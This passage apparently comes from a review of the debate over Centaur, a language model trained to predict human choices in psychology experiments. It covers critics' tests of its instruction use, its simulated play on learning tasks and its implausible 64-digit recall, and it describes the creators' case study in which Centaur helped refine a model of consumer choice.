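These results show that beating the cognitive models does not require understanding the task, but they are weaker evidence that Centaur fails to understand it. Even without instructions, the trial descriptions include what the participant did and how many points it earned, so an intelligent reader could work out much of the task. The misleading instruction is also a doubtful test, because Centaur was trained to predict people, not to follow instructions. A psychologist who read that instruction above a record of someone often choosing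 another letter would also predict that the person would keep ignoring it. In all four tasks, Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, so it does use the rest of the text to some extent.

Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), but had received no answer when it published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme, though he thought the study had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

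### Simulated participants

Predicting someone's next choice from their real history is easier than producing a plausible series of choices from scratch. A participant might pick the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying out, and pick the other one 45 times. A rule that predicts a repeat of the previous choice would be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same rule had to generate the choices itself, it would repeat its first choice on all 100 trials, even if that machine stopped paying out.

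Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks:

- **Reversal learning.** One of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials they swap. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less when it played by itself. In some runs it never changed its choice. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this comparison says little about human data.
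- **Horizon task.** People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play did not show this effect.
- **Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** People have to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had no training on this test. The specialised model beat it both at predicting choices and at simulating them, and Centaur made many more errors than people do.

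Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reached a more favourable conclusion. On the horizon task, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The findings are compatible if Centaur explores about as much as people overall but does not adjust its exploration to the number of choices left. Psychologists designed the task to measure that adjustment, so a similar average reward is not enough to show that Centaur explores as people do.

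### Lists of 64 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, complain that nobody had severely tested Centaur and that it lacks even the most basic constraints on human cognition. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, summarises one of their examples. Centaur had predicted people's answers well in digit-span tasks, which measure how long a list of digits someone can repeat. But it could also recall up to 64 digits perfectly, while people usually manage about seven. When it failed, it lost the whole list, whereas people typically forget or swap some of the digits.

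A transformer can access every digit in its prompt, so its design doesn't limit it to recalling seven. Training could teach Centaur to reproduce human errors on lists of familiar length without giving it anything like human memory. Varying only the length of the list revealed that Centaur's recall differs from people's, which better predictions at the original lengths could not have shown.

The critics' remaining objection is that a model could pass all these tests without explaining anything. Binz and colleagues' best answer is a case study in which they used Centaur to find an explanation. In an experiment on consumer choice, participants saw ratings of two products by four experts, some more reliable than others, and chose the product they preferred. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable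 expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formal model did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert.

They therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The model's score on Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, fell from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Centaur only needs to predict well here, because it is used to show which choices are predictable. The proposed mechanism is the weighted average, which psychologists can test by changing one expert's rating at a time. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* (2025), the team next plans to study which computations inside Centaur correspond to particular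 decision processes.
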